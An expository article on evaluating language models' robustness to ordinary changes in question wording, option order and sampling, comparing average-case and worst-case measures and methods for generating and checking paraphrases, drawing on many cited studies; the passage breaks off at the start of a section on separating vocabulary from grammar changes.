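# Measuring how robust language models are to ordinary changes in wording, option order and sampling

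## What is a non-adversarial perturbation, and what does it test?

Evaluators measure a language model's abilities mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A robustness test repeats part of that measurement after changing something that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a question, and compares the results. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation, and it is non-adversarial if nobody chose it for making the model fail.

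Here is a school science question in its original form and after three such changes.

| Version | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? A. Oxygen, B. Nitrogen, C. Carbon dioxide, D. Argon | B, nitrogen |
| Reworded | Earth's atmosphere consists mainly of which gas? A. Oxygen, B. Nitrogen, C. Carbon dioxide, D. Argon | B, nitrogen |
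| Options reordered | Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? A. Argon, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen, D. Oxygen | C, nitrogen |
| Run again | The original text, unchanged | B, nitrogen |

A model that knows the answer should choose nitrogen all four times. The letter should stay the same after the rewording and on the second run, but it should change after the reordering, because nitrogen has moved and B is now carbon dioxide. The last row is there because the same text can get two different answers, since language models usually draw each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread.

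The usual benchmark score comes from the first row alone. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the best-known similar benchmarks present each question in one fixed wording, as Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. The score is the share of questions the model answered correctly under one wording, one option order and, commonly, one run. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, treat accuracy on a single wording as just one noisy observation.

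*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is a random part that averages zero. Suppose a model gets the gas question right 70% of the time, so that $x_i = 0.7$. A single run records either 1, which is 0.3 too high, or 0, which is 0.7 too low. Miller uses $\epsilon_i$ for the randomness of the run, but it can also cover changes in wording and option order if $x_i$ is the average over those as well. Across thousands of questions the errors largely cancel, so the total can be fairly steady even though the result on any one question is a poor guide to how the model usually does on it.

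### Terms and notation

A question, written $q$, is the underlying request, whatever words express it. A wording is one particular text that expresses it. A variation of $q$ fixes a wording, an option order and a run. $D_q$ is a probability distribution over the variations of $q$, which means a statement of how likely each one is, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 if the model answers a variation correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's average performance on the question is then

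$$\Pr_{v \sim D_q}[Y(v) = 1],$$

the chance of a correct answer when someone draws the variation $v$ at random from $D_q$. The notation follows Faghih and colleagues, except that they vary only the wording and hold everything else still. They also note that $D_q$ is generally unknown. Nobody has a list of all the ways people would ask about the atmosphere, with the frequency of each. So they write a handful of rewordings, check them, and give each the same weight. That is a choice, and the resulting estimate is about the chosen distribution.

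Evaluators often want to know about the deployment distribution, which is the requests and settings that occur when a model is in use, with the frequency of each. $D_q$ may or may not resemble the corresponding part of this distribution.

A template is the text that surrounds every question in a benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues used one that contained an instruction to reply with only an option number, followed by the question and a numbered list of options. They reworded the questions but kept the template and the option order the same. They also took the model's most probable token as its answer, which removes randomness from the run. Because only the wording changed, they could attribute a change in the answer to it.

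A change is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same, whether or not the change is adversarial. An attacker can use a faithful paraphrase, and a tester who isn't trying to make the model fail can change the correct answer by inserting "not" into a question at random.

A change is adversarial when the tester picks it by searching for inputs on which the model fails. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts changes designed to induce failure with its own rewordings, which are meant to reflect natural variation in language. The same edit can be adversarial or not, since a swapped pair of letters can come from a search for the most damaging typo or from a random number generator. A tester who writes twenty innocent rewordings and reports only the worst result has therefore carried out a small attack, even if they didn't intend to.

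Attacks estimate worst-case robustness, which is performance on the most damaging input in an allowed set $S_q$, or $\min_{v \in S_q} Y(v)$. Random draws estimate average-case robustness, which is the expected performance given above. If a model answers 19 of 20 equally likely variations of a question correctly, its average-case figure for that question is 0.95 and its worst-case figure is 0. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness by the worst case, as one minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks, and uses a separate measure for how little a model's output distribution changes when the input changes slightly. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes an intermediate goal, training image classifiers to withstand most perturbations rather than all, because guarding against all of them can considerably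 reduce ordinary performance. The average seems the more natural target for users who are not trying to break anything, though that needs an argument.

### A model can be consistent and wrong

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is agreement among a model's answers across variations, whether or not they are right. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) defined the two separately in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They asked models to complete each fact in several phrasings, such as which channel the series *Homeland* "premiered on" or "originally aired on". For comparison, they included a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for that type of fact. The baseline was 100% consistent and 23% accurate. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, was 61% consistent and 48% accurate, and for only about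 30% of the facts did it give the right answer under every phrasing.

Much stronger models still make consistent errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions, three of them from professional exams. They changed the questions in up to ten ways, including rewording and option reordering, and made three variants of each kind. They scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as high. The table shows their results beside invented answers to the gas question. In each invented example, the first answer is to the original version and determines whether the model counts as right.

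| Consistency | Answer | Invented example | Share of 23,170 cases in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | nitrogen, nitrogen, nitrogen, nitrogen | 84.5% |
| Low | Right | nitrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, argon | 6.8% |
| Low | Wrong | oxygen, nitrogen, argon, oxygen | 3.5% |
| High | Wrong | oxygen, oxygen, oxygen, oxygen | 5.2% |

The models gave 2,014 wrong answers, and 1,213 of those (60%) were highly consistent. High-consistency answers were wrong less often than low-consistency ones (about 6% against about 34%). But someone without an answer key who kept only the consistent answers would have discarded a tenth of the cases and kept most of the errors. Raising the consistency threshold does not help much. With a threshold of 0.5, consistent errors made up 7.2% of all cases, and with perfect agreement required, 5.05%.

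Negation, one of the ten changes, makes the figure harder to interpret. It reverses the question, so the right answer changes, and a model that repeats its old answer has missed the reversal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that negation needs a separate interpretation. The rate of consistent errors was broadly similar across most of the ten kinds of change, so the overall picture probably does not depend on negation.

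How consistent a model looks also depends on what the tester varies. Among the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), higher accuracy went with lower consistency under rewording, at a correlation of −0.51. Among the larger models, the correlation was +0.79. Part of the reason is probably that four of the 34 models each chose the same option number every time. These four have identical scores on each of the six benchmarks, all between 0.22 and 0.27, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Such a model looks perfectly consistent when the tester only rewords the questions, but the content of its answers changes whenever the tester shuffles the options.

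### Where these tests come from

The approach draws heavily on software engineering. Engineers often test a program as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Some of these tests, called metamorphic tests, check how the output responds to a known change in the input, so engineers don't need to know the correct output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea to language systems with CheckList, a method and software tool. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should leave the label the same and counts a failure if the prediction changes. This makes the test easy to run on ordinary unlabelled text, but it measures only consistency and cannot detect a wrong prediction that stays the same after the change.

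Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services that classify text as positive, neutral or negative, using tweets about airlines. They counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability shifted by more than 0.1. Changing a place name, such as Cuba to Canada, caused failures in 20.8% of cases for Google's service and 14.8% for Amazon's. Swapping two neighbouring letters caused failures in 5.6% to 10.4% of cases across the services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Adding a random web address or user handle caused failures in 24.8% of cases for Amazon's. Replacing Cuba with Canada changes what a tweet says, but it counts as "meaning-preserving" for this task because the sentiment stays the same.

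A year later, Moradi and Samwald (2021) explicitly contrasted their perturbations with adversarial attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They argued that adversarial inputs are worst cases that seldom occur in real use, and that most methods for finding them require access to the model's internals. They instead built 14 perturbations, seven that alter characters and seven that alter words, and mostly chose at random where to apply them. Nearly all the character changes had already been used in research on attacks, so the novelty in these was applying them without searching for worst cases.

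They ran these on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, after training each model separately for five tasks, including classifying questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. With at most one perturbation per text, character changes lowered the average scores by 8 to 18 points out of 100, and word changes by 7 to 12. These models are long out of date, so the results can't be used to judge current ones. The methods are still in use, for example in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), which applies character-level and word-level noise to models compressed by storing their parameters less precisely.

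A drop in score is evidence of fragility only to the extent that the altered question still has the same answer, so the most useful part of Moradi and Samwald's study today may be its check on the perturbations themselves. They showed 20 people the altered texts next to the originals. For changes the researchers expected to be harmless, such as typos and repeated words, 94% of the texts kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and scrambled word order, only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label, while 12% made sense but needed a different label and 49% no longer made sense. The researchers had filtered the first three of these by hand before testing the models, but not scrambled word order, so some of the large drop it caused (BERT fell from 90.4 to 74.5 on question classification) may come from questions nobody could have answered.

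Evaluators use many other perturbations. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026), for instance, alters the formatting of the template and adds keyboard typos, markup and invisible or look-alike characters. Other evaluators vary the number of worked examples in the prompt. Wording, option order and sampling deserve closer study because an entry in a multiple-choice benchmark implicitly fixes all three, and because they vary without anyone making a mistake. They are also easier to interpret. A bad enough typo can spoil a question, and an extra worked example gives the model new information, so a changed answer may be reasonable. A careful rewording or a shuffled list of options does neither, so it doesn't justify a changed answer. Sampling differs from both because running the same text twice changes nothing in the input. It shows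 how much a model's answers vary by chance alone, and without that figure evaluators can't tell whether a rewording caused a changed answer.

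## Why might ordinary variation say more about real use than an attack?

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a model the same question, each in their own words, and none of them is trying to make it fail. If $D_q$ describes how they ask, the expected number of wrong answers is

$$10{,}000 \times \left(1 - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim D_q}[Y(v)]\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, which for $Y$ is the chance of a correct answer. The formula does not include $\min_{v \in S_q} Y(v)$, the quantity that an attack estimates. A successful attack shows that some variation in the allowed set $S_q$ fails, but it doesn't show how often people use that variation. The minimum is 0 whether a tenth of the 10,000 people use it, which causes 1,000 wrong answers, or nobody does, which causes none.

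The full argument for testing with ordinary variation runs as follows:

1. People who are not trying to make a model fail choose their words without regard to whether it will fail on them.
2. The share of their requests that go wrong therefore depends on the expectation over $D_q$.
3. Random draws from $D_q$ estimate that expectation, and a search for failures does not.
4. The variations that the tester draws resemble the ones people use, so the estimate carries over to real use.

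An attack that searches for failures can't easily show how often they occur, because it moves toward prompts that have already caused them. The share of failures among the prompts it tries mostly reflects how good the search is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, criticise automated attacks for finding extreme failures without showing how probable they are. Random draws let a tester estimate that probability. If 10 of 200 randomly drawn variations fail, the failure rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

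### Searching longer lowers the score

The worst result also depends on how many variations the tester tries. If a model succeeds on each wording with probability $p$, independently of the others, it succeeds on all $k$ wordings with probability $p^k$.

| Success on each wording | All of 10 succeed | All of 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

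A "worst of $k$" score depends partly on $k$, the number of wordings tested. A model that is right 99% of the time and is tested on 100 wordings gets about the same worst-case score as a model that is right 90% of the time and is tested on 10, even though its error rate is a tenth as high.

The worst-case score depends only partly on $k$, the number of wordings tried, because successes on different wordings of a question are not independent. If a model is always right on 90 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other ten, its worst-case score is 90% however many wordings the tester tries. How fast the score falls as $k$ grows therefore gives some indication of whether failures cluster on a few questions. But two worst-case scores are comparable only at the same $k$, which is a good reason to include $k$ in the names of measures such as Reliable@k (the chance that all $k$ wordings succeed).

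The fall is large in real data. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called RobustAlpacaEval from a small set of varied user requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked each one and revised it where needed to keep it fluent and faithful to the original meaning. Including the original, each request had eleven wordings. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, estimated the probability that each response was better than GPT-4 Turbo's own, so a score of 50 means the two were judged equally good.

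For Llama-2-70B-chat, Cao and colleagues found the worst score in every possible combination of a given number of wordings, then averaged those worst scores. The average was 29.2 with one wording, 21.0 with two, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with all eleven. They chose ten paraphrases because the decline levels off, but the eleventh wording still lowered the average by 0.55 points, more than 5% of the remaining score. Any randomness in the responses or the judge's scores would also lower the minimum, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores tends to be lower than a single score even if all the wordings are equally good.

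### Many attack texts are unlike natural ones

The older attacks on text classifiers mostly found variations that were not typical of what people write, so the minimum score under attack was not a reliable guide to common failures.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, studied attacks on BERT and two similar models. One attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them with supposed synonyms. Wang and colleagues trained a detector to tell attack texts from originals, then limited the attacks to texts that the detector did not flag. On film reviews, the success rate against BERT fell from 82.2% to 8.5% for DeepWordBug, from 80.5% to 35.2% for TextFooler and from 84.7% to 13.9% for BERT-Attack. They concluded that the models were less fragile than earlier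 work had claimed.

This test is partly circular because the detector's examples of "non-natural" text came from the attacks themselves. A text can pass because it doesn't resemble that attack's output, even if it doesn't read like something a person would write. The detector also wrongly flagged up to 18.9% of the original texts, depending on the dataset and the attack. The drop in success shows that most of these attacks leave recognisable traces, but human readers are a better test of naturalness.

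Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran that test with 378 people, using reviews that nine word-replacing attacks had altered successfully. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attack texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. They also judged whether each review was positive or negative. Their answers differed from the original label for 28.14% of the attack texts and 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement on attack texts.

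Those two findings undermine the attacks in different ways. If readers give a text a different label, the change has probably altered its meaning, and the model may not have made a mistake. The test is still valid when readers merely find the text odd, but such text is probably rare in ordinary use. The attacks also differed a lot. For two of them, participants agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, close to chance, while for four others they agreed about as often as for unaltered reviews. Even with the least suspicious attack, people thought the texts were altered 46.5% of the time. The texts were all short English reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criterion depends on the threat. A spammer who only has to get past an automatic filter may not care whether the message reads well.

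An attack can do damage both by editing the text at all and by searching for the most harmful edit. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two effects by replacing tokens at random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, the attack used the model's gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would affect its error, to shortlist 50 replacement tokens. It then tried them all and kept the most damaging. The control put a random token from the model's vocabulary in the same position. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse, with up to 5% or 30% of tokens replaced.

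| Model | Attack, 5% | Random, 5% | Attack, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The attack did more damage in every comparison. It also caused a larger change in the text the models generated. For GPT-2, the distance between the outputs before and after the edits, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for the attack and 0.18 for random tokens at the 5% level. At the 30% level, the distances were 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 for random tokens.

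GPT-2 scores 3.92 on the unedited passages, so random tokens raised the score about 60% as much as the attack did at the lower rate and 65% as much at the higher one. The search made things worse, but most of the harm on these passages came from replacing tokens at all. The comparison isolates what the search adds, but the random column shouldn't be read as an estimate of performance in use. The models are small and mostly old, the experiment measured prediction rather than correct answers, and a random vocabulary token in the middle of an encyclopedia sentence isn't ordinary variation.

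Attacks don't have to produce odd text. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instructs a language model to paraphrase factual questions to expose another model's weaknesses while strictly preserving the meaning, and suggests devices such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The paraphrases may well be grammatical, and a person could have written them. But they come from a search for wording that makes the model fail, so their failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

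### The case for the worst wording

Cao and colleagues argue that the worst score over fluent, equivalent wordings is a crucial measure because it gives a lower bound on performance. The objection about naturalness doesn't apply to their argument, since they deliberately left out damaged text such as shuffled sentences and deleted words. People had checked every wording in the set, so a model should be able to handle all of them.

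Scores varied very widely with wording. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4 on the worst wording of each request, 29.2 on average and 54.9 on the best. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the figures were 5.4, 20.0 and 39.9. All seven models scored below 10 on their worst wordings. In one case, Llama-2-7B-chat was asked to judge from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. It answered that the email probably was spam under the original wording (a score of 0.99) and that it probably wasn't under a paraphrase (0.0005). These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

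A model's lowest score across wordings matters even when nobody is attacking it, because a person usually asks once, in one wording, and gets the result of that wording rather than the average. People also cannot easily learn to avoid the bad wordings. Cao and colleagues tried to predict which wordings would do badly from the probability the model assigned to the text and from its internal activations, and neither helped much. When they showed the models pairs of wordings and asked which would lead to the better response, the Llama models and ChatGPT chose correctly between 49.8% and 53.0% of the time.

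The worst case also has a theoretical advantage over an average, which can change with the distribution of variations. If a model succeeds on every variation in $S_q$, its average is 1 under any distribution over $S_q$, so the tester doesn't need to know how people actually write.

That guarantee requires the minimum over the whole set of wordings, however, and a tester who has tried eleven can't rule out that a twelfth would be worse. The worst observed score is therefore a lower bound for the wordings tested, but an upper bound on the true minimum. It is also an odd estimate of anyone's experience, because it describes a population in which every person, for every request, happens to pick the wording that is worst for that particular model.

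It is unclear how far the worst wordings are bad in themselves. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for 13%. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven, the figures would be about 0.8% and 9%. Cao and colleagues take the low overlap to mean that the worst wording depends on the model. But chance variation in a single response or score could produce much the same pattern. Running each wording several times would help distinguish these explanations.

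The choice of measure can change what a developer does. Cao and colleagues tried averaging a model's next-token probabilities over all the paraphrases of a request, so that every wording leads to the same response. For Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised the worst score from 4.8 to 17.3 and lowered the average from 24.0 to 17.3. A developer who wanted the highest worst score would adopt the method, even though it takes several times as much computation, while one who wanted the highest average would reject it.

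### When the worst case is the right target

When an attacker chooses the variations, a model's average and worst-case performance are nearly the same. The attacker picks variations because the model fails on them, so most of the attacker's requests produce failures and the expected score is close to the minimum. "Worst of $k$" is also meaningful here, because $k$ can be the number of attempts the attacker is able to make.

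Even without an attacker, the worst case matters if a single failure could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose that kills someone. A low average failure rate may still be too high, and random testing may miss the failure. A tester who draws 1,000 random variations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. A search for the worst case might find it, and a developer could then fix it without knowing exactly how common it was.

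Scale has a similar effect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance that at least one of $n$ requests produces some unwanted behaviour as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that request $i$ produces it. If every $p_i$ is one in a million, the chance is about 63% after a million requests and over 99.99% after ten million. Deployed models handle billions of requests a day, according to Jones and colleagues, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. But a large $n$ doesn't by itself make the average irrelevant. If a model gets 2% of routine questions wrong, it gets 2% wrong at any scale. Scale changes the target only where the tolerable *number* of failures is fixed, and especially where it is zero.

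The risk in real use depends on the worst request the model will actually receive, which is less extreme than the worst conceivable one. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from small samples. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the behaviour being studied, fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. They used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk at 90,000 requests, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on the test requests and the later ones coming from the same distribution.

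### Measures between the average and the worst

A quantile is the simplest compromise. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) proposes estimating a model's score under each of many templates and reporting the whole distribution, including quantiles such as the 5th percentile, the score that 5% of templates fall below. Unlike a minimum, a quantile does not keep falling as the tester adds templates from the same source, and the extra templates make its estimate more precise. The method is designed to work with less than 5% of the possible template-question combinations, which makes it practical.

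A quantile ignores how bad things get beyond it. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harm in language model responses, deals with this by averaging over the tail. It gives each prompt a risk value $L$, finds the level $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$ that 95% of prompts do not exceed, and reports

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95} = \mathbb{E}[L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}],$$

the mean risk among the worst 5% of prompts. *SHARP* applies this to different prompts, but the same formula would work for variations of one question if the outcome were a graded score.

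Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, connect the two extremes with a continuous scale. They work with a loss $\ell$, a number that is higher the worse the model does, and compute

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}[\ell(v)^q]\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this measure is the ordinary average. Raising $q$ gives more weight to high losses, and as $q$ goes to infinity the measure approaches the highest loss. If a model has a loss of 1 on 19 of 20 equally likely variations and a loss of 10 on the other, the measure is 1.45 at $q = 1$, 7.4 at $q = 10$ and 9.7 at $q = 100$.

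Rice and colleagues applied it to image classifiers tested on images with small pixel changes. Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, show why the intermediate values are useful.

| Training method | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1000$ | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On randomly changed images | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
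| On attack images | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Training on randomly changed images gives the lowest average loss and still beats training on attack images at $q = 10$, but by $q = 100$ the order has reversed. The two ends of the table alone show a trade-off, but not how much weight on rare failures it takes to change which method does better.

Choosing $q$ is difficult. Robey objects that its value has no clear relationship to the resulting robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. "The worst 5%" means something to a hospital or a bank in a way that "$q = 100$" does not. The scale also adds little when answers are either right or wrong. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a model fails on a fraction $f$ of the variations of a question, the formula reduces to $f^{1/q}$, which is just the question's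 failure rate, rescaled. Quantiles have a similar problem, since the quantile of a list of zeros and ones is usually a zero or a one. With right-or-wrong scoring, these measures are more useful across templates or questions than within a single question.

Eshra and colleagues search for rare failures while keeping track of their probability. Their method draws prompts from a stated distribution, keeps a fixed fraction with the most severe responses, generates new prompts near those, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds and finds the target behaviour in a fifth of the final set, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. They used it to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimate applies only to the distribution they started from.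 They build their prompts by mapping random numbers to nearby tokens, so the prompts need not resemble human requests, and they warn that the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### The variations have to resemble those of use

The same limit applies to the plain average. Suppose a tester rewords the question about Earth's atmosphere only in complete sentences, and the model answers 98% of them correctly. If half of the people who ask it type fragments such as "main gas in air", and the model answers 80% of those correctly, its real success rate is 89%. Testing another thousand complete sentences would make the 98% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 89%.

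The *total variation distance* between two distributions limits the size of such errors. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of variations. If the tester's distribution and the deployment distribution for a question are a distance $\delta$ apart, the two success rates can differ by at most $\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ is at least 0.5, because fragments make up half of real use and the tester gives them a probability of 0. The bound therefore allows an error of 50 points or more, although the actual error is 9. The bound is weak unless the two distributions are close, and a tester who has never compared the generated wordings with users' own has no estimate of $\delta$.

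## How are paraphrases made and checked, and what do they reveal?

A tester can reword a benchmark's template or its questions. Rewording the template changes the instruction around every question, for instance from "Choose the correct option" to "Which option is right?". Rewording the questions means changing each one separately while keeping the instruction the same.

The two affect a benchmark score differently. Suppose a change of wording moves the model's expected score on question $i$ by $t + e_i$, where $t$ is the same for every question and $e_i$ varies around zero. Over $n$ questions, the benchmark score moves by

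$$t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

If the $e_i$ are independent and typically about 30 points in size, the second term is only about 1 point with 1,000 questions, because the rises and falls mostly cancel. Adding more questions shrinks this term further but doesn't reduce $t$. A new template can produce a large $t$. Rewording each question separately mostly produces the second term, although $t$ isn't zero if the rewordings are harder on average than the originals.

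In many applications, a developer writes the template and users write the questions. Tests that reword the template therefore mostly help a developer choose an instruction, while tests that reword the question are closer to what happens when many people ask the same thing in their own words.

### Rewording the template

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), the largest early study of templates, covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote roughly 200 alternative templates for each of 25 tasks, and an annotator checked them all. About 90% were valid for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84% were valid for the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-bench Hard.

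Tiny edits had large effects, and the same edit could help one model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the letter task raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by an average of 46 points and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 28. Changing a comma to a colon in a question about which of two words rhymes with a third raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 8% score suggests that the model often replied in a form the scoring script didn't accept, and part of the increase may be a scoring error.

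The rankings of these models, all now old, also changed. In 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid templates that put most pairs of models in opposite orders. This is a worst case, because they chose the two templates that disagreed most for each task. Agreement between rankings across all of a task's templates, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 for BIG-bench Hard.

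They also found that removing the invalid templates hardly changed the rankings, and concluded that nobody needs to check templates by hand. This is reasonable for an average over 200 templates, where a few bad ones have little effect. The conclusion doesn't hold for rewordings of a single question, because a tester usually has only five or ten of them, and one bad rewording is enough to make a model look unreliable on that question.

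### Writing and filtering rewordings of a question

*Same Question, Different Answers*, by Faghih and colleagues, describes a full procedure for paraphrasing questions. GPT-4.1-mini writes the candidate paraphrases. Each prompt forbids any change of meaning and contains one cue, either structural (reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms, switch between active and passive) or stylistic (formal, casual, polite, confident and so on). The cues are meant to add variety, since a model asked repeatedly for "a paraphrase" tends to produce much the same sentence.

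The first filter removes rewrites that are too close to the original. It counts the words the two texts share, divides by the number of words in the shorter text, and keeps the rewrite only if the result is below 0.8. For example, the original question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" has eight words. The rewrite "Earth's atmosphere consists mainly of which gas?" has seven, five of which are in the original, so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71, and the filter keeps the rewrite. "Most of Earth's atmosphere is made up of which gas?" shares seven of the original's eight words, so the overlap is 0.88 and the filter removes it.

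The second of these is a natural way to ask the question. But the measure ignores word order, so a rewrite that only rearranges the sentence nearly always fails, and the paraphrases that pass tend to use new words.

Each pair then goes through two checks on meaning. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini answers yes or no to whether the original and the rewording could be used interchangeably. The same model wrote the rewordings, so this check may miss its mistakes. The second check uses a different, much smaller model trained to recognise entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The original and the rewording must each entail the other with a probability of at least 0.75.

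An example shows why both directions matter:

- Original: "How many whole numbers from 1 to 10 are at least 7?" The answer is 4 (7, 8, 9 and 10).
- Reworded: "Of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, how many exceed 7?" The answer is 3 (8, 9 and 10).

The rewording reads well, and its overlap with the original is 9/12, or 0.75, so it passes the first filter. Entailment holds in one direction, because any number that exceeds 7 is at least 7. It fails in the other because 7 itself is at least 7 but doesn't exceed 7. A check in only one direction could therefore let this pair through. A model that answered 4 to the original and 3 to the rewording would be right both times, but the answer key would still list 4 for the rewording, so the tester would wrongly record a failure caused by wording.

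This problem, called meaning drift, is hard to catch with the common shortcut of comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because texts on the same subject get similar numbers. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. They used two-way entailment on medical exam questions, with a stricter threshold of 0.85, and required two of three entailment models to agree. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed. Two model judges then rejected 23 of those, and a clinician reinstated eight, which left 1,761. The entailment check therefore removed 224 rewordings, and the later review removed only 15. The clinician reviewed only rewordings that had passed the entailment check, so we don't know how many good ones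 it removed.

Strictly, entailment is a relation between statements, not questions. So an entailment check probably works better on medical questions, which describe a patient at length before asking anything, than on short factual questions.

Finally, Faghih and colleagues had five people judge whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Their verdicts matched the automatic checks for 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 96.9% from SimpleQA (obscure facts), 94.6% from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school word problems).

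Some studies check their paraphrases less carefully. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini reword each of about 53,000 questions five times, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, and left manual checks for later work. They support the rewordings by noting that models gave more distinct answers as wordings were added. But adding a wording can't reduce the number of distinct answers, even if the wording is bad. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth rewording, which suggests that the two are equally difficult but not that either preserves the meaning.

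### Changing only the words or only the grammar

A free paraphrase changes vocabulary and sentence structure together, so it can't show which of them affects the model. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of change separately on 23 models, using three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases).

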